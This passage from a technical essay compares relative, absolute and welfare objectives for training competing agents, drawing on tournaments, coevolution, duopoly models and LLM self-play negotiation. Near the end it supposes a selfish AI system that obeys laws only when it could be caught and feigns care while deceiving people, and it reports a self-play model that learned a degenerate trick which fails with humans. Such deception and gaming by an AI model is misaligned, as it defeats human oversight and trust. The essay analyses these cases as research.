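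Selection on the group's actual points is a further safeguard. Milchtaich studies the effect of increasing everyone's concern for others by a given amount, whatever the result. But in Wang and colleagues' system, a reward network that made players more altruistic but lowered their total score would lose fitness, and networks with higher totals would replace it.

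## What is lost and gained in training signal

The choice of objective also affects how much an agent can learn from each game. Comparing an agent with its opponents can make a small improvement easier to detect, but an agent that always wins or always loses learns nothing from the comparison.

### Opponents that improve with the learner

An agent that trains alone on a fixed task has nothing left to learn once it has mastered the task. Developers can add harder tasks, but Rosseau and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of work and that the hardest task still limits what the agent can learn. Opponents that are also learning can keep raising the difficulty, because when one agent finds a better strategy, the others have to adapt, and their new strategies set a harder problem for the first. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum. Rosseau and colleagues cite a simulated game of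 hide-and-seek in which agents passed through several phases, each requiring more sophisticated cooperation and tool use. They suggest that rewards weighted by relatedness would start a similar arms race, but this is still a hypothesis.

*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes how W. D. Hillis tried to evolve sorting networks in the early 1990s. These are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Ordinary evolution produced poor networks. Hillis then evolved a second population of test lists against the networks, and the best resulting network was only one comparison longer than the best one known.

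Opponents that keep learning create a curriculum even without a relative objective. Leibo and colleagues' agents in Gathering were rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves, but each still faced an improving opponent. A developer who switches to absolute scores therefore keeps the curriculum as long as the opponents keep learning.

Relative scores have the advantage that a player can always gain by improving, because two equally strong players each win half their games however strong they are. An absolute score may have a maximum, and an agent that reaches it can learn nothing more from the score. But if both players can reach the maximum together, a relative objective still rewards getting ahead once they do, and a player can then get ahead only by lowering the other's score.

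Rank also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so the same player still wins if a developer doubles everyone's points. This helps when agents train on several games, because a game with scores in the hundreds could otherwise dominate one with scores below ten. The difference between two payoffs, however, doubles when the points do. Even rank depends on the players' points being comparable with each other. In a negotiation where one player values the items more highly, halving that player's points can change who wins.

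### Luck that affects every competitor

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked when a firm should pay workers by rank instead of by output. One reason to use rank is that it isn't affected by luck that all workers share. A bad year may lower every worker's output, or a biased supervisor may overrate them all, but neither changes who did best.

The same reasoning applies to agents that play on random maps. Suppose an agent's score is its skill, plus its own luck with variance σ², plus luck from the map with variance τ². The score then has variance σ² + τ². If two agents play on the same map, the map's luck cancels out of the difference between their scores, and that difference has variance 2σ². The difference is therefore less noisy than a single score when τ² is greater than σ².

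The table shows how many trials are needed to reduce the standard error of each comparison to 1 point, assuming each agent's own luck has a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Comparison | Map luck of 4 points | Map luck of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with a fixed score | 25 | 10 |
| Two agents on the same map | 18 | 18 |
| Two agents on different maps | 50 | 20 |
| One agent with the average of nine others on the same map | 10 | 10 |

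A rival's score on the same map is a better standard than a fixed score when the maps vary a lot, but a worse one when they vary little, because the rival's own luck adds noise. The average score of nine rivals works well in both cases, since most of their individual luck cancels out.

A developer can also get this benefit without having agents play each other, by running each agent separately on the same maps and comparing the results. Luck from the map still cancels out, and no agent can lower another's score. Group-relative scoring of language models works this way. A hard question lowers the average reward of the whole group, and subtracting that average removes the effect. The SPIRAL self-play method similarly removes the first player's advantage by subtracting the average result for that seat.

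A grader can likewise compare two answers side by side or mark each one separately. A grader that compares them can still choose the better one even if it is too generous to both. If it marks them separately, a developer can subtract one mark from the other, which cancels any generosity common to both. Separate marking also stops one answer from sabotaging the other, but it may lose some precision, because choosing the better of two answers may be easier than marking each consistently. Lazear and Rosen similarly point out that employers can sometimes rank workers more cheaply than they can measure each worker's output.

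Lazear and Rosen prove that paying by rank, by output or by comparison with a fixed standard can all lead workers to invest efficiently in their skills, if workers care only about their average income. But in their model, output depends only on a worker's own skill and luck, so nobody can sabotage a rival. The model therefore leaves out the main disadvantage of relative scoring in games where agents can harm each other.

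### Even and uneven matches

The model also shows why winning or losing provides the most training signal when the players are evenly matched. Suppose two players have skills μ₁ and μ₂, each player's score is their skill plus independent luck, and the higher score wins. Player 1 wins with probability G(μ₁ − μ₂), where G is the cumulative distribution of the difference in luck. Player 1's chance of winning rises with its skill at the rate g(μ₁ − μ₂), where g is the density of that difference. If luck has an ordinary bell-shaped distribution, g is highest when the skills are equal.

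The table assumes that each player's luck has a standard deviation of 1.

| Player 1's lead in skill | Chance of winning | Effect of 0.1 more skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +2.8 percentage points |
| 1 | 76% | +2.2 |
| 2 | 92% | +1.0 |
| 4 | 99.8% | +0.05 |

If the score were player 1's own total, 0.1 more skill would raise its average score by 0.1 in every row. Under win rate, the same improvement raises the score less than one-fiftieth as much in the last row as in the first. The weaker player also gains little there, since the same improvement raises its chance of winning by only 0.05 percentage points.

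This is why the Capture the Flag system matched agents of similar skill. Lazear and Rosen likewise find that firms get the wrong amount of effort when they mix strong and weak workers at random. Firms cannot fix this by letting workers choose a league, because under the efficient prizes everyone prefers to join the strong one. In training, the developer can assign the opponents. The difference between payoffs would not fade if a player's points kept rising with its skill, so the loss comes from counting wins rather than from comparison itself.

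### What can replace win rate in Go

In Go, the payoff is always relative to the opponent, since the result is a win or a loss and even the margin in points is a lead over the other player. The absolute objective is already the chance of winning, so a developer can change only the opponents or the standard of comparison.

Fixed reference opponents, like Melting Pot's bots, are the simplest standard. They are hard to choose, since a panel with too many similar opponents would favour agents that beat that type. Liu and colleagues used a method called Nash averaging to choose football opponents. They took ten teams from earlier training runs and collected a million matches between them. They then treated the choice of team as a game in which two imaginary players each choose a mixture of teams and try not to be beaten by the other's mixture. The solution gave weight to only three teams, which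 became the fixed opponents.

Adding a copy of an existing team does not change the result. In rock-paper-scissors, the solution gives each move a third of the weight. With a second scissors player, the two scissors players share one third, so a rock player gains nothing.

A fixed panel eventually becomes too easy. Once an agent wins nearly every game (the bottom row of the table above), further improvement hardly changes its score. The developer then needs stronger opponents, such as frozen copies of earlier champions.

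Exploitability is a standard that does not depend on a panel at all. It measures how much the best possible opponent could gain against an agent. For a strategy s in a two-player zero-sum game,

exploitability(s) = max_b u(b, s) − v,

where u(b, s) is the payoff of an opponent that plays b, and v is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so exploitability is 0.25. Playing each move a third of the time brings it down to zero.

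In complex games, nobody can calculate the best opponent, so developers have to search for one. Jaderberg and colleagues had two professional game testers play Capture the Flag against the same pair of agents. The testers could talk to each other freely, but after twelve hours of practice they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. This is evidence that the agents had no obvious weakness, although a better opponent might have found one. AlphaStar's exploiters search for weaknesses during training instead, but this requires training additional agents and continuing the search as the main agents change.

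Exploitability is a dangerous training target in games that are not constant-sum. In the two-firm market, a firm that produces 4 limits its rival's profit to 16. If it produces 12, the price is zero and neither firm can earn anything. Training a firm to minimise its rival's best possible profit would therefore produce extreme payoff spite.

Regret avoids this problem because it concerns the agent's own payoff. It is the difference between what the agent earned and the most it could have earned against the other players' actions. The table gives each firm's regret when both produce the same amount.

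| Output per firm | Profit | Best profit against the rival's output | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 20.25 | 2.25 |

Regret is highest at the relative equilibrium, where both firms produce 6, even though each firm's relative score is zero in all three rows. Regret therefore reflects waste that a relative score does not capture. But it also penalises firms that cooperate by producing 3, since each could earn more by producing 4.5. An agent can also have low regret while doing badly. If one firm floods the market by producing 12, the other cannot earn anything, so its regret is zero if it produces nothing.

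In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the players' regrets equals the sum of their exploitabilities. If both players' average regret approaches zero over many games, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Regret is therefore a sound target in these games, but calculating it requires estimating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### One result for thousands of actions

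A win or loss at the end of a long game gives little information about which actions helped. The three possible results of a Capture the Flag match carry at most 1.6 bits, and agents with no other reward learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues' baseline agent, which had hand-tuned rewards for game events, did learn, but its skill levelled off below that of strong human players. The agents that surpassed those players had event rewards that the outer loop had adjusted.

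Added rewards can distort behaviour if an agent values them too highly. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk in football by giving each part of the reward its own discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. An agent could then plan far ahead for goals but value the small rewards for moving towards the ball only in the short term. The outer loop tuned these discount factors as well as the weights.

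Counting only wins gives sparse feedback, but an objective can be relative without being sparse. OpenAI Five subtracted the enemy team's reward throughout the game, so its agents had frequent feedback and a fully relative objective. An absolute payoff can also be sparse if it arrives only at the end. For example, Liao and colleagues first tried to train two open-weight language models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, by having each negotiate with itself. The models reached so few deals that they could not improve even in the first round.

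### Opponents that win too often

When two populations train against each other, one may become so strong that it wins every game. Scores are then identical within each population, so selection can't favor the better members of either, and random changes gradually erode the skills of both. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) calls this disengagement and suggests preventing it by rewarding the stronger population for winning less often.

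They call the learners hosts and their opponents parasites, because a natural parasite that kills its host too quickly may die before it can spread. Let x be a parasite's share of wins divided by that of the best parasite in its generation, so that the best one always has x = 1. Its fitness is

f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v²,

where v is the virulence, which the developer sets between 0.5 and 1. (Cartlidge and Bullock write it as λ.) Fitness is highest at x = v.

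| Wins relative to the best parasite | Fitness at v = 1 | Fitness at v = 0.75 | Fitness at v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At maximum virulence (v = 1), the parasite that wins most (the leader) is the fittest. At v = 0.75, a parasite does best if it wins three-quarters as often as the leader. At v = 0.5, the leader has zero fitness. SPADE has a similar purpose in rewarding the writing of problems that the solver only sometimes solves.

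Cartlidge and Bullock first tested the formula on a simple game between two evolving populations, hosts and parasites. Each population had 25 strings of 100 binary digits, all initially zero. Each string played five random opponents, and the string with more ones won each match. A mutated digit became a one with probability 0.75 in parasites and 0.5 in hosts, which gave the parasites an advantage.

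In a typical run at maximum virulence, the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175, and again from 250 to 500. During these periods, the parasites drifted towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50, the levels that mutation alone would produce. At those levels every parasite beats every host, so only a rare, large mutation could re-engage the populations. Cartlidge and Bullock then repeated the run with the same random numbers but lowered virulence to 0.75 at generation 250, and the second disengagement did not occur. In a run with a virulence of 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both reached higher levels than mutation alone would produce.

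These were single runs chosen as typical, so they do not show how large the average benefit is. Disengagement was also less likely when populations were larger or each string met more opponents, because scores then varied more. The formula is better at preventing disengagement than reversing it, because if every parasite already wins every game, all have x = 1 and therefore equal fitness at any virulence.

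Lower virulence also gives the hosts weaker opposition, and Cartlidge and Bullock found that too little virulence could leave both populations engaged but stuck at a mediocre level. They expected the right setting to change during training and had no automatic way to find it. Cartlidge later reported that reduced virulence also worked in more complex tasks, including sorting networks. *Rules of Engagement* also tested a virulence that changes during the run. *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (2011) describes a learning method that adjusts virulence continuously. In experiments with sorting networks and maze navigation, this method was more efficient than a fixed reduced virulence.

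A developer who uses this remedy should keep the hosts and discard the parasites, since selection has favoured parasites that sometimes lose. The parasites lose only as often as their own fitness requires, so their objective still does not include the hosts' welfare.

### Strategies that go in circles

Each agent in a series can also beat the one before it without any overall improvement. Suppose each new champion beats the previous one in 76% of games, which corresponds to a lead of 200 Elo points. If the first is rated 1,000, a developer who rates each champion only by its games against its predecessor will rate the fourth at 1,600 and expect it to beat the first in 97% of games. But if the strategies repeat in a cycle of three, as in rock-paper-scissors, the fourth plays exactly like the first and wins only half of their games.

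Cartlidge and Bullock produced such a cycle in a second experiment, in which hosts tried to match parasites' digits and parasites tried to avoid being matched. A host usually had to match the ones of a parasite with many ones and the zeros of a parasite with many zeros. It won if it matched at least 30 digits. When parasites had mostly ones, hosts evolved more ones. The parasites then switched to zeros, and the hosts followed.

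They compared reduced virulence with a common remedy called resource sharing. In ordinary scoring, a player gets one point for each opponent it beats. With resource sharing, all the players that beat an opponent divide one point between them, so a player scores more for beating opponents that few others can beat. The table describes typical runs.

| | Ordinary scoring | Resource sharing |
|---|---|---|
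| Virulence of 1 | Cycling, with occasional disengagement | Hosts divide into two groups of specialists |
| Virulence of 0.5 | Hosts become generalists | Hosts specialise at first, then become generalists |

With resource sharing alone, the hosts as a group won about half their games, but each specialist was vulnerable to parasites that played the other half of the game. Variety within a population therefore does not guarantee that any one agent is robust. Reduced virulence made parasites easier to match, which gave hosts less reason to specialise.

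Developers can look for cycles by playing current agents against their opponents' ancestors. If training is making progress, an agent should beat old opponents as well as new ones. Cartlidge found that plots of these results can be ambiguous and recommended using other displays alongside them. A fixed panel of opponents also helps, because a cycling agent will do better and then worse against it. Switching to an absolute objective would not stop the cycle in rock-paper-scissors, because absolute and relative objectives are equivalent in that game.

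### Three objectives in one negotiation game

The most direct comparison of objectives in language-model training is Liao and colleagues' 2024 negotiation experiment. They trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on a game in which two players divide a collection of books, hats and balls. After exchanging messages, each player privately submitted a list of the items it wanted, and a deal counted only if the two lists added up to the whole collection.

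In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself, which gave 1,000 records, one from each player's side. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the records with above-average rewards. They ran up to ten rounds separately for each weight λ on the other player's points. They also collected 1,175 games in which paid human players played against the absolute and welfare versions.

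The table shows results before and after training. A deal is efficient if neither player could get more without the other getting less.

| | Absolute (λ = 0) | Welfare (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score in self-play | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Score with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Agreements in self-play | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Agreements with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
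| Efficient deals in self-play | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Efficient deals with people | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

The welfare score adds both players' points, so 12.1 is about 6 points per player, only slightly more than the 5.8 under the absolute objective. In self-play, the welfare version reached fewer agreements but found efficient deals almost twice as often. In games with people, the absolute version reached efficient deals more often.

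Most of the improvement came from following the rules and reaching agreement, not from negotiating better. In games with people under the absolute objective, scores rose with training (a correlation of 0.29), but the correlation disappeared among games that ended in a deal. False or inconsistent statements also fell, from 27% to 6% of messages under the absolute objective and from 24% to 4% under the welfare objective. GPT-4 scored 4.3 under the absolute objective and 8.8 under the welfare objective without this training, so a stronger model would have had less to gain from it.

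The relative version (λ = −1) always had an average score of zero in self-play, so Liao and colleagues tested each round's model in 100 games against GPT-4. They found no significant improvement. The model reached more agreements with itself as training went on, but about 95% of its preliminary games with people ended without an agreement.

The model had learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. Suppose two players agree to divide three books, two for the first player and one for the second. If both submit the other's share, the first submits one book and the second submits two. The total is still three, so the game accepts the deal. But if only the first player does this, both submit one book, the total is two, and both score zero. So the habit worked when the model played itself but failed with almost anyone else.

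The filtering method explains much of this. Before training, the model reached agreement in about 34 of 500 games under the other two objectives, where both players' records of a deal could pass the filter, giving up to 68 records. Under the relative objective, only the player who came out ahead scored above average, so the same number of deals would give at most 34. With so few examples, a strange habit that happened to produce deals could easily dominate the training data.

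The researchers then relaxed the filter for the relative version to also keep deals in which both players scored zero. This gave the model more examples, but it rewarded agreement in a game where an equal deal is worth no more than no deal. The filter also never kept a refusal, although a player about to get the worse half of a deal does best by refusing. The model therefore could not learn to refuse by imitating only the selected records, and nothing in the method directly discouraged it from accepting bad deals.

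The relative objective was probably part of the problem, because it gives players a reason to refuse deals, which makes useful examples rarer. Liao and colleagues attribute the strange habit to the scarcity of deals, and say that this kind of self-play works only if the initial model is already likely to succeed in the desired way. The lack of improvement against GPT-4 is better evidence of failure than the low rate of agreement with people, since a player with a relative objective loses nothing when a negotiation fails.

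SPIRAL's later gains in reasoning suggest that a win-or-lose reward can train language models if training also uses lost games. SPIRAL makes moves less likely when they lead to a below-average result. But SPIRAL and GameSmith used only win-or-lose scoring, so they do not show whether the same models would have learned more from their own points or from the players' combined points.

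## What is lost in strength against opponents

A developer who gives up relative scoring may worry that the resulting agents will be too weak to compete. Weakness could mean that an agent scores less than its opponent in a match, that it earns less than other agents over many matches, or that opponents can profit by mistreating it. An objective that makes an agent weaker in one of these ways can make it stronger in another.

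### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs that would play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against each other. *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* describes the rules of his first tournament, in which each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against itself and against a program that chose at random. If both players cooperated in a round, they got 3 points each, and if both defected, they got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0.

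The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It had the highest average score but did not win a single match, as Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) point out in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*. Tit for tat defects only in reply to a defection, so it cannot collect the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator more often than its opponent does. Each of its matches therefore ends in a draw or a loss by 5 points.

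The two measures can give very different results, for example when three copies of tit for tat and two programs that always defect play one another under Axelrod's rules.

| Program | Wins | Draws | Losses | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 0 | 812 |

Defectors rank first by win rate, although they score about half as many points as the other programs. If a developer used win rate as fitness, defectors would replace those programs, and each player's score per match would fall from 600 points to 200.

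Tit for tat's success also depended on the circumstances. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament and found that the result depended on its design, the payoffs and the definition of success. A more forgiving program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won that tournament if anyone had entered it. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a rerun of the second tournament with the original Fortran programs. Tit for tat won again, but the original entries were especially favourable opponents for it. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every kind of setting.

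Mistakes are a particular problem for tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A generous version sometimes cooperates after a defection, which ends the retaliation.

### Partners and rivals

*Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) defines two kinds of strategy that correspond to different ideas of strength. A partner never defects first, and an opponent that pushes the partner's average payoff below that of mutual cooperation also earns less than it would have under mutual cooperation. A partner can earn less than its opponent, but no opponent can profit by exploiting it. A rival never earns less than its opponent, whoever the opponent is, but it may earn very little.

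Rivals earn little against each other because, in a match that will eventually end, a rival can never be the first to cooperate. If it were, an opponent that always defected would finish ahead of it. Two rivals therefore both defect in every round and get 1 point each per round.

Whether tit for tat is a partner depends on how long matches last. Let δ be the probability of another round after each one, and call the four payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Tit for tat is a partner if

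δ > (T − R)/(T − P) and δ > (T − R)/(R − S).

With these payoffs, the limits are ½ and ⅔, so matches must last more than three rounds on average. If δ is ½ or less, no strategy that depends only on the previous round can be a partner, because even the threat of defecting forever is too weak to deter a defection.

Instead of always defecting, a rival can use an extortionate strategy. It cooperates just often enough that its opponent does best by always cooperating, but it keeps most of the gain. The version in the table takes two-thirds of the players' combined earnings above the 1 point each would get from mutual defection. The figures are average points per round in a very long match.

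| Strategy | Against a copy of itself | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Tit for tat that forgives 10% of defections | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Extortionate | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Always cooperating is the only strategy here that gives up much protection against defectors. The forgiving version of tit for tat loses a tenth of a point per round to a defector, and the defector earns only 1.4 points, less than half of what it could get by cooperating.

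In experiments with human opponents, an extortionate program outscored every person it played, but a generous program earned more on average because people cooperated less with the program that kept taking the larger share. McAvoy and colleagues attribute this reluctance to fairness. Participants who were told they were playing a computer cooperated equally with both kinds of program. Extortion therefore works better against opponents that care only about their own points, as agents trained on an absolute objective do.

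In simulations reported in the 2018 paper by Hilbe and colleagues, large populations and long matches favoured partners, while small populations and short matches favoured rivals. The case of one defector in a population that otherwise plays tit for tat illustrates both effects. In a population of two, the defector scores higher at any match length. In matches of 200 rounds, tit for tat already has the higher average in a population of three. In matches of three rounds, it needs a population of at least five, and in matches of two rounds the defector has the higher average at any population size.

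The speed of learning also matters when two separate populations play each other. The 2015 paper by Hilbe and colleagues describes earlier work in which extortion evolved in whichever population adapted more slowly. The slow learners were in effect committed to their demands, and the faster population learned the best reply, which was to cooperate unconditionally. This could be a problem for the separate ranking pools discussed earlier. If a developer trains one pool less often than the other, the agents in that pool could become extortionate, even if no agent is ever compared with an opponent.

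A strategy can sometimes be both a partner and a rival. Murase and Baek (2020) searched exhaustively for such strategies in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*. One they found, CAPRI, cooperates, accepts punishment for its own mistakes, punishes its opponent's, returns to cooperation afterwards, and defects in all other cases. It did very well in their evolutionary simulations. But a strategy can be both only if matches are effectively endless, because in a match with a finite expected length a partner must cooperate first and a rival must not.

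### Two firms with different objectives

Both firms in the two-firm market have had the same objective so far. Suppose instead that firm 1 puts a weight of λ on firm 2's profit, firm 2 maximizes only its own profit, and each firm knows the other's objective. Firm 1 then produces 12(1 − λ)/(3 − λ), and firm 2 produces 12/(3 − λ).

| Firm 1's weight λ | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
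|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (relative) | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| −½ | 5.1 | 3.4 | 17.6 | 11.8 |
| 0 (absolute) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| +½ | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| +1 (welfare) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 |

When its rival produces 6, the welfare-maximiser stops producing, because any output of its own would lower the price by enough to reduce total profit. The rival then earns 36, the highest total possible, so the welfare-maximiser has met its objective. A developer who cares only about the total might accept this, but a firm that has to pay its costs out of its own profits could not survive it.

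At the other end of the table, firm 1 earns more with a relative objective than with an absolute one. Its rival knows that firm 1 will produce 6 whatever the rival does, so the rival's best reply is to cut back to 3, and firm 1 earns 18 instead of 16. Against a rival that cares only about its own profit, −1 is the most profitable weight. Visible spite can therefore raise an agent's own profit, and scoring agents on their own points will not necessarily remove it.

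This works only if the rival knows about the disposition and does best by yielding to it. If firm 1 produces 6 while its rival still expects it to produce 4, and so produces 4, firm 1 earns only 12. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that wants points will defect whether or not it thinks the other player is spiteful, so a reputation for spite gains nothing.

A spiteful firm also does badly against another spiteful firm. The next table gives a firm's own profit for each combination of objectives.

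| Own objective | Rival is relative | Rival is absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | 0 | 18 |
| Absolute | 9 | 16 |

If selection in a large population depended only on average profit, the two objectives would coexist. Relative firms would spread until they made up 2/11 of the population (about 18%), where both types would earn 14.7 on average. If selection instead compared firms in pairs, relative firms would replace all the absolute ones, because they earn 18 to the absolute firm's 9 whenever the two meet. Every firm would then earn zero profit.

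### Preferences that evolve because others can see them

Economists have studied this effect by letting selection act on preferences rather than actions. Each player chooses its actions to satisfy its preferences, but its success depends only on its payoff. Bester and Güth showed in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* that which preferences selection favors depends on whether the players' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Actions are complements if each player wants to do more when the other does more, and substitutes if each wants to do less.

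Possajennikov later extended their model to cover spite. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, restate his result for a game in which player i chooses an action a and earns

uᵢ = aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ).

Here m is a positive constant, and κ measures how much each player's action helps or harms the other. If players can see one another's preferences and always play the resulting equilibrium, the only evolutionarily stable weight on the other's payoff is

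λ = κ/(2 − κ).

In the two-firm market, κ = −1 and m = 12, so selection on absolute payoffs produces mild spite, with a stable weight of −⅓. Each firm produces 4.5 and earns 13.5, compared with 16 if neither had any spite. A firm that dropped its spite alone would earn even less, about 13.0, because its rival would raise output to 4.8. If κ is ½ instead, each player's action helps the other, and the same selection produces mild altruism, with a stable weight of +⅓. Each player then earns 67.5, compared with 64 if both were selfish.

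DiGiovanni and colleagues show that preferences of this kind are no longer the only stable outcome once players can also commit to a fixed action. In the market, a firm that always produced 4.5 without considering its rival would do as well as the mildly spiteful firms. If working out the best reply carries even a small penalty, fixed actions win in a single game, and the only stable outcome is the ordinary equilibrium, in which each firm produces 4. But learning a separate action for every game also carries a penalty. In their simulations of agents that play many games, preferences about others' payoffs evolved again when the penalty for game-specific settings was large enough.

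An AI system trained on many different games seems closer to the second case, since one general disposition may be easier to learn than a separate rule for each game. This is an analogy, because the simulations did not involve neural networks. The model also assumes that players know each other's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players could learn these preferences through repeated play, but acknowledge that players often have reason to misrepresent them.

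These results suggest changing which games agents train on, separately from how agents are scored. Macé and colleagues propose removing games with strategic substitutes, such as Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver known to prefer a crash to losing can expect the other to swerve. If training contains many such games, selection may favour spite as a commitment even when every agent is scored on its own points. Removing them would also deprive agents of practice at standing up to threats, which they may need later.

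### Worse offers for less spiteful agents

The same reasoning lies behind the worry that rivals will offer worse deals to an agent that they see as less spiteful. Suppose that in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, a proposer offers x out of 10 points. A responder with weight λ accepts if

x + λ(10 − x) > 0.

A responder with no spite accepts any positive offer, but one that puts a weight of −½ on the proposer's payoff refuses anything up to 3.33 of the 10 points. A proposer who knows this must offer slightly more. If a developer visibly removed the spite, the agent would lose about a third of the total.

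Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small in practice, because other agents will usually underreact. These agents may not know enough about an AI system's training to work out its preferences, or they may have committed to a bargaining policy before the developer made the change. Macé and colleagues add that their proposals are most likely to matter when the developer has failed to give the AI system the intended goals. A worse deal for such a system is no loss to the people whose goals it was supposed to have.

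The bargaining example partly supports them. If half the responders are spiteful and proposers cannot tell which, a proposer who offers everyone just over 3.33 points keeps about 6.67, while one who offers almost nothing averages about 5 because the spiteful half refuse. Proposers therefore make the higher offer to everyone, and an agent whose developer quietly removes its spite still receives that offer.

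If many developers do the same, however, proposers may change their behaviour. Once fewer than a third of responders are spiteful, proposers do better by offering almost nothing and accepting some refusals. If a fifth are still spiteful, a fifth of negotiations would fail, whereas none failed when half were spiteful. Reducing spite across a population could therefore cause more conflict before it causes less. The example has only two types of responder and one offer, so behaviour in real negotiations might change more gradually.

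The claim that others underreact also weakens the case for spite as a commitment, because a threat changes nobody's behaviour if nobody notices it. When preferences are hard to observe, removing spite does little to weaken an agent against its opponents, and selection favours spite as a commitment only weakly. Both effects grow as preferences become easier to observe. Developers therefore cannot assume both that spite deters opponents and that opponents will not notice its removal.

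An agent can also deter mistreatment without spite. Tit for tat punishes a defector by defecting, which earns 1 point in that round instead of 0. An agent with an absolute objective can learn to do this if it will meet the same opponent again. Spite has an advantage mainly in single encounters or near the end of a series, when carrying out a threat would lose the agent points and bring no future benefit.

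### Selection among AI developers

A broader argument is that competition will favour selfish AI systems whatever their developers intend. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies adapt and copy the systems that perform best and abandon the rest. A system that obeys the law only when it might get caught breaking it has more options than one that always obeys, so it may earn more for its owner. Companies that refuse to use such systems could lose business to those that do, and a few careful developers would not be enough to prevent this.

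This argument concerns selfishness, meaning a weight of zero on others' payoffs. Like the two-firm market, it counts against deploying a welfare-maximiser among selfish agents, but it does not show that spiteful agents would win. An agent that spends money to harm one of many competitors mostly helps the others, for the same reason as in Schaffer's model. The argument would favour spite only if there were very few competitors or if they yielded to visible threats.

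Selfishness does not necessarily make an AI system more successful, because a system spreads when people choose to use it. If people prefer systems that care about human welfare, caring helps a system spread. Similarly, parents' concern for their children is genuine and also helps their genes spread. A selfish system might pretend to care, but it would have to understand its situation and deceive people over a long period, and developers may be able to detect and remove it first.

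Cooperators can also succeed as a group if they deal mainly with one another. This might be easier for AI systems than for animals, because AI systems could inspect each other's code instead of relying on appearances. They may also be better at making successors that share their goals, so fewer selfish members would arise in the group. Both advantages are speculative. A neural network's weights do not clearly show what it will do, and a system would have to assume that the code it inspected was the code being run.

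Competition between groups could make agents helpful to their teammates but hostile to everyone else. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) uses prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language-model agents to test the hypothesis that repeated play and group competition together produce strong cooperation within groups, although neither does so reliably alone. But Macé and colleagues warn that selecting groups by their relative success could favour spite towards outsiders, as competition between groups may have done in humans.

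### Partial and conditional concern for others

One possible compromise is a moderate weight on others' payoffs. In the two-firm market, two firms with a weight of +½ earn 17.6 each, slightly more than two selfish firms do. But a firm with this weight earns only 11.5 against a selfish rival, while the rival earns 23.0. A firm would earn more by being selfish whichever type it meets, so selection on profit would remove the moderate weight unless such firms mostly met each other. This problem differs from Milchtaich's finding about unstable equilibria, which concerns players who all have the same weight.

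A firm can avoid most of the loss by making its concern for rivals conditional. If it used a weight of +½ only with rivals that did the same, it would earn 17.6 with them and 16 with selfish ones. It would have to tell the two kinds apart correctly, because a selfish rival that passed as cooperative could earn 18.4 and leave the firm with 14.7.

Firms that meet repeatedly can judge each other by what they do. Suppose both produce 3 and earn 18 points per round, and each will switch permanently to 4 if the other produces more than agreed. A firm that cheats by producing 4.5 gains 2.25 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the probability of another round is above about 53%. Two firms with purely absolute objectives can therefore reach the welfare outcome, and neither can profitably exploit the other. Their customers pay higher prices,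 as with any collusion.

McAvoy and colleagues studied a learning rule that protects a player in another way, by balancing total payoff against equality. They tested it in the snowdrift game, where a player facing a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting too. Two selfish learners often ended up with one always cooperating and the other always defecting. When one of them used the fairness-based rule, the pair usually settled on an equal split, either by both cooperating or by taking turns. This protection comes from the weight the rule gives to equality, which can also lead a player to lower both payoffs.

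### Language models among exploitative opponents

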